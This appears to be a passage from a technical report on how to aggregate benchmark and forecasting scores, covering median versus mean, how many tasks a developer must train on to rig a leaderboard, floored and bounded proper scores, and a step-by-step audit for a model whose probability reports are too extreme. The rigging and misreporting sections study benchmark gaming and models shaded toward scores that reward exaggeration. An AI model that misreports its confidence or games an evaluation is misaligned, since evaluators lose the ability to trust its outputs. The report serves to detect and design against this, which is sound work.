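*FLARE* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ranks embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and similar tasks, without using labeled data. It measures how much each model's numbers help predict another model's numbers for the same text. With eight models, each gets seven such scores, and its final score is their median. A few pairs are badly mismatched, for instance because the two models split text differently, and these pairs distort the mean for reasons unrelated to quality.

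Jiang and colleagues compared the model rankings from each aggregate with rankings from labeled tasks on 11 datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.70 for the median, 0.56 for a trimmed mean and 0.52 for the mean, and the median was best or joint best on nine datasets. Correlations across eight models are noisy, but these results are good evidence that the median mostly removed noise. In forecasting, a single miss could come from bad luck, bad judgment or a bad label, and a similar check is rarely available.

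*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades language models on nine measures of how they use financial data tools. It ranks them by the mean of the nine scores and uses the median only as a check. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with a mean of 0.788 and a median of 0.828. To show how robust the median is, Cao and colleagues suppose that the model's "pass rate" score fell from 0.530 to 0. The mean would drop to 0.729, but the median would stay at 0.828.

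Pass rate measures whether the final answer is factually correct. A model could therefore choose sensible tools in a sensible order, get every answer wrong and keep its median score. This makes the example a better argument for the mean than for the median. (On FinTrace's scale the lowest possible value is actually 0.2, which would put the example's mean at 0.751.) In the actual data, switching to the median only swapped two neighboring models in the middle of the table.

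### How many tasks a developer must rig

Robustness can also mean that a leaderboard is hard to cheat. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, asked how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. They assumed that the model would then score perfectly on those tasks and the same as before on the others.

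The study compared four rules for combining scores across tasks. Under the mean, the developer picks the tasks with the most room for improvement until the gains close the gap to the leader. Under the median, the model has to match the best rival median on about half the tasks, and further gains don't help. Under pairwise majority, it has to do at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks. Under the mean win rate, it needs a high rank on most tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model would have to improve on to catch the leader on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks.

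| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | BIG-Bench Hard models that need five tasks or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 | 12 | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | 0.49% |

The mean win rate is clearly the hardest to rig for a typical model. The last column matters more in practice, because the developers most likely to cheat already have a model near the top. For those models, pairwise majority is slightly harder to rig than the mean win rate. The median is no harder to rig than the mean on BIG-Bench Hard. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under the mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to rig is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This gives little protection, since standard software solved the problem exactly for both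 benchmarks. Their assumptions make rigging easier than it often is in practice, because leaked test data often raises scores only partly and can harm performance elsewhere.

An aggregate that is hard to rig doesn't necessarily reward honest reports. The mean win rate is the hardest of the four rules to rig, but it rewards reports of 0 or 100% when the evaluator compares forecasts question by question. Honest reports remain optimal under the mean of a proper score, although the mean is among the easiest rules to rig. A forecasting benchmark can protect against both rigging and misreporting by averaging a proper score and asking only about events that haven't happened yet, whose answers can't leak into training.

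### Limiting outliers while keeping the mean

An evaluator can often deal with outliers before combining the scores, most simply by using a bounded proper score such as the Brier score, which caps the loss from any one question at 1. The drawback is low sensitivity to rare events. *Pitfalls* gives an example with 50 questions that have a 50% chance of yes and 50 that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions has an average Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers their Brier score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. If the rare events are pandemics or bank failures, a user might well prefer the first forecaster. The Brier score also does little to deter rounding, since reporting a 1% belief as 0 worsens the expected score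 by only 0.0001.

Another option is to keep the log score but limit how small a probability can be. If the evaluator raises reports below 1% to 1% and lowers those above 99% to 99% before scoring, for example, an honest report still has the best possible expected score. But a model whose belief is 0.3% does equally well with any report below 1%, so the score is proper but no longer strictly proper at the ends.

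If the evaluator instead applies the 1% floor only to the probability given to what happened, the score becomes improper. A report of 0 then earns a perfect score when the event doesn't happen and loses no more than a report of 1% when it does. By a calculation done for this report, 0 is the best report for every belief below about 2.7%. The log reward of Ye and colleagues, described in the reinforcement learning section, had such a floor, at 0.1%. Limiting the report itself avoids the problem, and the limit should be below any probability users need to distinguish from zero.

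Evaluators can also remove bad questions if the decision doesn't depend on the outcome. If an organizer reviews only the questions that the crowd got wrong and cancels one in five of them, the decision does depend on it. For an answer that the crowd favors, the formula for outcome-dependent weights then gives a best report of 91.8% when the model's belief is 90%. This distortion is small, but it has the same cause as the one from trimming. Evaluators can avoid it by reviewing every question, or a random sample, without looking at the forecasts.

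Setting the rule before anyone knows the answers is better still. For tests on past events, *Pitfalls* recommends using only questions for which the evaluator could by now have confirmed every possible answer. This excludes "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", because a yes could be confirmed early but a no can't be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset had resolved early in this way. A strict rule leaves fewer questions, and some bad ones will still get through.

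Adding independent questions reduces the influence of each one. One miss at 99.99% confidence adds 0.092 to the average log loss over 100 questions, but only 0.0009 over 10,000. More questions don't help if 2% of the new answers are wrong too. Good questions are also scarce. On the prediction site Manifold, more than half the questions that resolved each month in late 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters, and some were personal, such as whether the question's author would lift weights that day.

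Finally, an evaluator can publish a median for description but use the mean to choose and train models. Agarwal and colleagues recommend also plotting the share of runs above each score, so that readers can see both the typical result and the very bad ones. Publishing a median works only as long as it has no consequences. If customers start comparing medians, developers have a reason to keep whichever checkpoint has the best one. Lotteries can make contests honest, but they don't help someone who has to choose a model to use.

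### Auditing a model for misreporting

An evaluator who suspects that a model exaggerates can test for it with resolved questions that the model hasn't trained on:

1. Split the questions into two halves, keeping questions about the same event together.
2. On the first half, multiply the log-odds of every report, ln(q/(1 − q)), by a single factor a, and find the value of a that gives the best mean log score.
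3. Apply that factor to the second half and check whether the mean score improves.

If the score improves when a is below 1, the reports were too extreme, and if it improves when a is above 1, they were too cautious.

Suppose each half has 1,000 questions. In each half, the model reports 80% on 500 questions, 350 of which come out yes, and 97% on the other 500, 450 of which come out yes. The best factor is 0.63, which turns 80% into about 70% and 97% into about 90%. The table shows the results on the second half and, for comparison, includes a forecaster who always says 80%. Lower is better in the first three rows.

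| | Model's own reports | After rescaling | Always 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score | 0.1575 | 0.1500 | 0.1600 |
| Mean log loss | 0.509 | 0.468 | 0.500 |
| Median Brier score | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.0075 | 0.0000 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0 |

Rescaling improves both means, so the reports were too extreme. A second sign is that the model beats the constant forecaster on the Brier score but loses to it on the log score, which more heavily penalizes misses at 97%. When the scores disagree like this, the evaluator should look at the most confident reports first.

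The last two rows come from splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*Reliability* is the squared gap between each report and the share of questions with that report that came out yes, averaged over all questions. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, where a group is all the questions with the same report. *Uncertainty* is b(1 − b), where b is the overall share, here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In the example, rescaling removes nearly all the reliability error and does not change the resolution. The model gave the two groups different probabilities, but both were too high.

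Reliability can be misleading without resolution. *Pitfalls* gives the example of predicting, for each of 100 cardinals, whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% has perfect reliability. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Its reliability is worse by 0.0005, but its resolution is better by 0.0019, so its Brier score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099).

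The audit needs a fair number of questions. In the example with 80% and 97%, the Brier score improves by more than three standard errors with 1,000 independent questions, but by only about one with 100.

Like poor calibration in general, a factor below 1 doesn't prove misreporting. Wrong labels can also make honest reports near 0 or 100% look too extreme, so the evaluator should check the labels of a random sample of confident reports, hits as well as misses. The evaluator should then use the rescaled reports to recompute the aggregate the developer used to select or train the model. In the example, rescaling worsens the median from 0.04 to 0.09. If the developer chose the model by its median, the exaggeration improved the score used to choose it, as the definition of misreporting requires. Stronger evidence would come from training the same model twice, once with the suspect aggregate and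 once with a plain mean, and comparing the two factors.

Fitting a single factor that multiplies the log-odds can also miss some distortions. The factor can't change reports of exactly 0 or 100%, whose log-odds are infinite, so the evaluator should count those separately and check how often they are wrong. It also adjusts reports above and below 50% symmetrically, whereas questions that close early reward reports that are too high, whatever the model believes. The weights this creates multiply the odds by a constant, so the evaluator could detect the distortion by also fitting a constant that is added to the log-odds.
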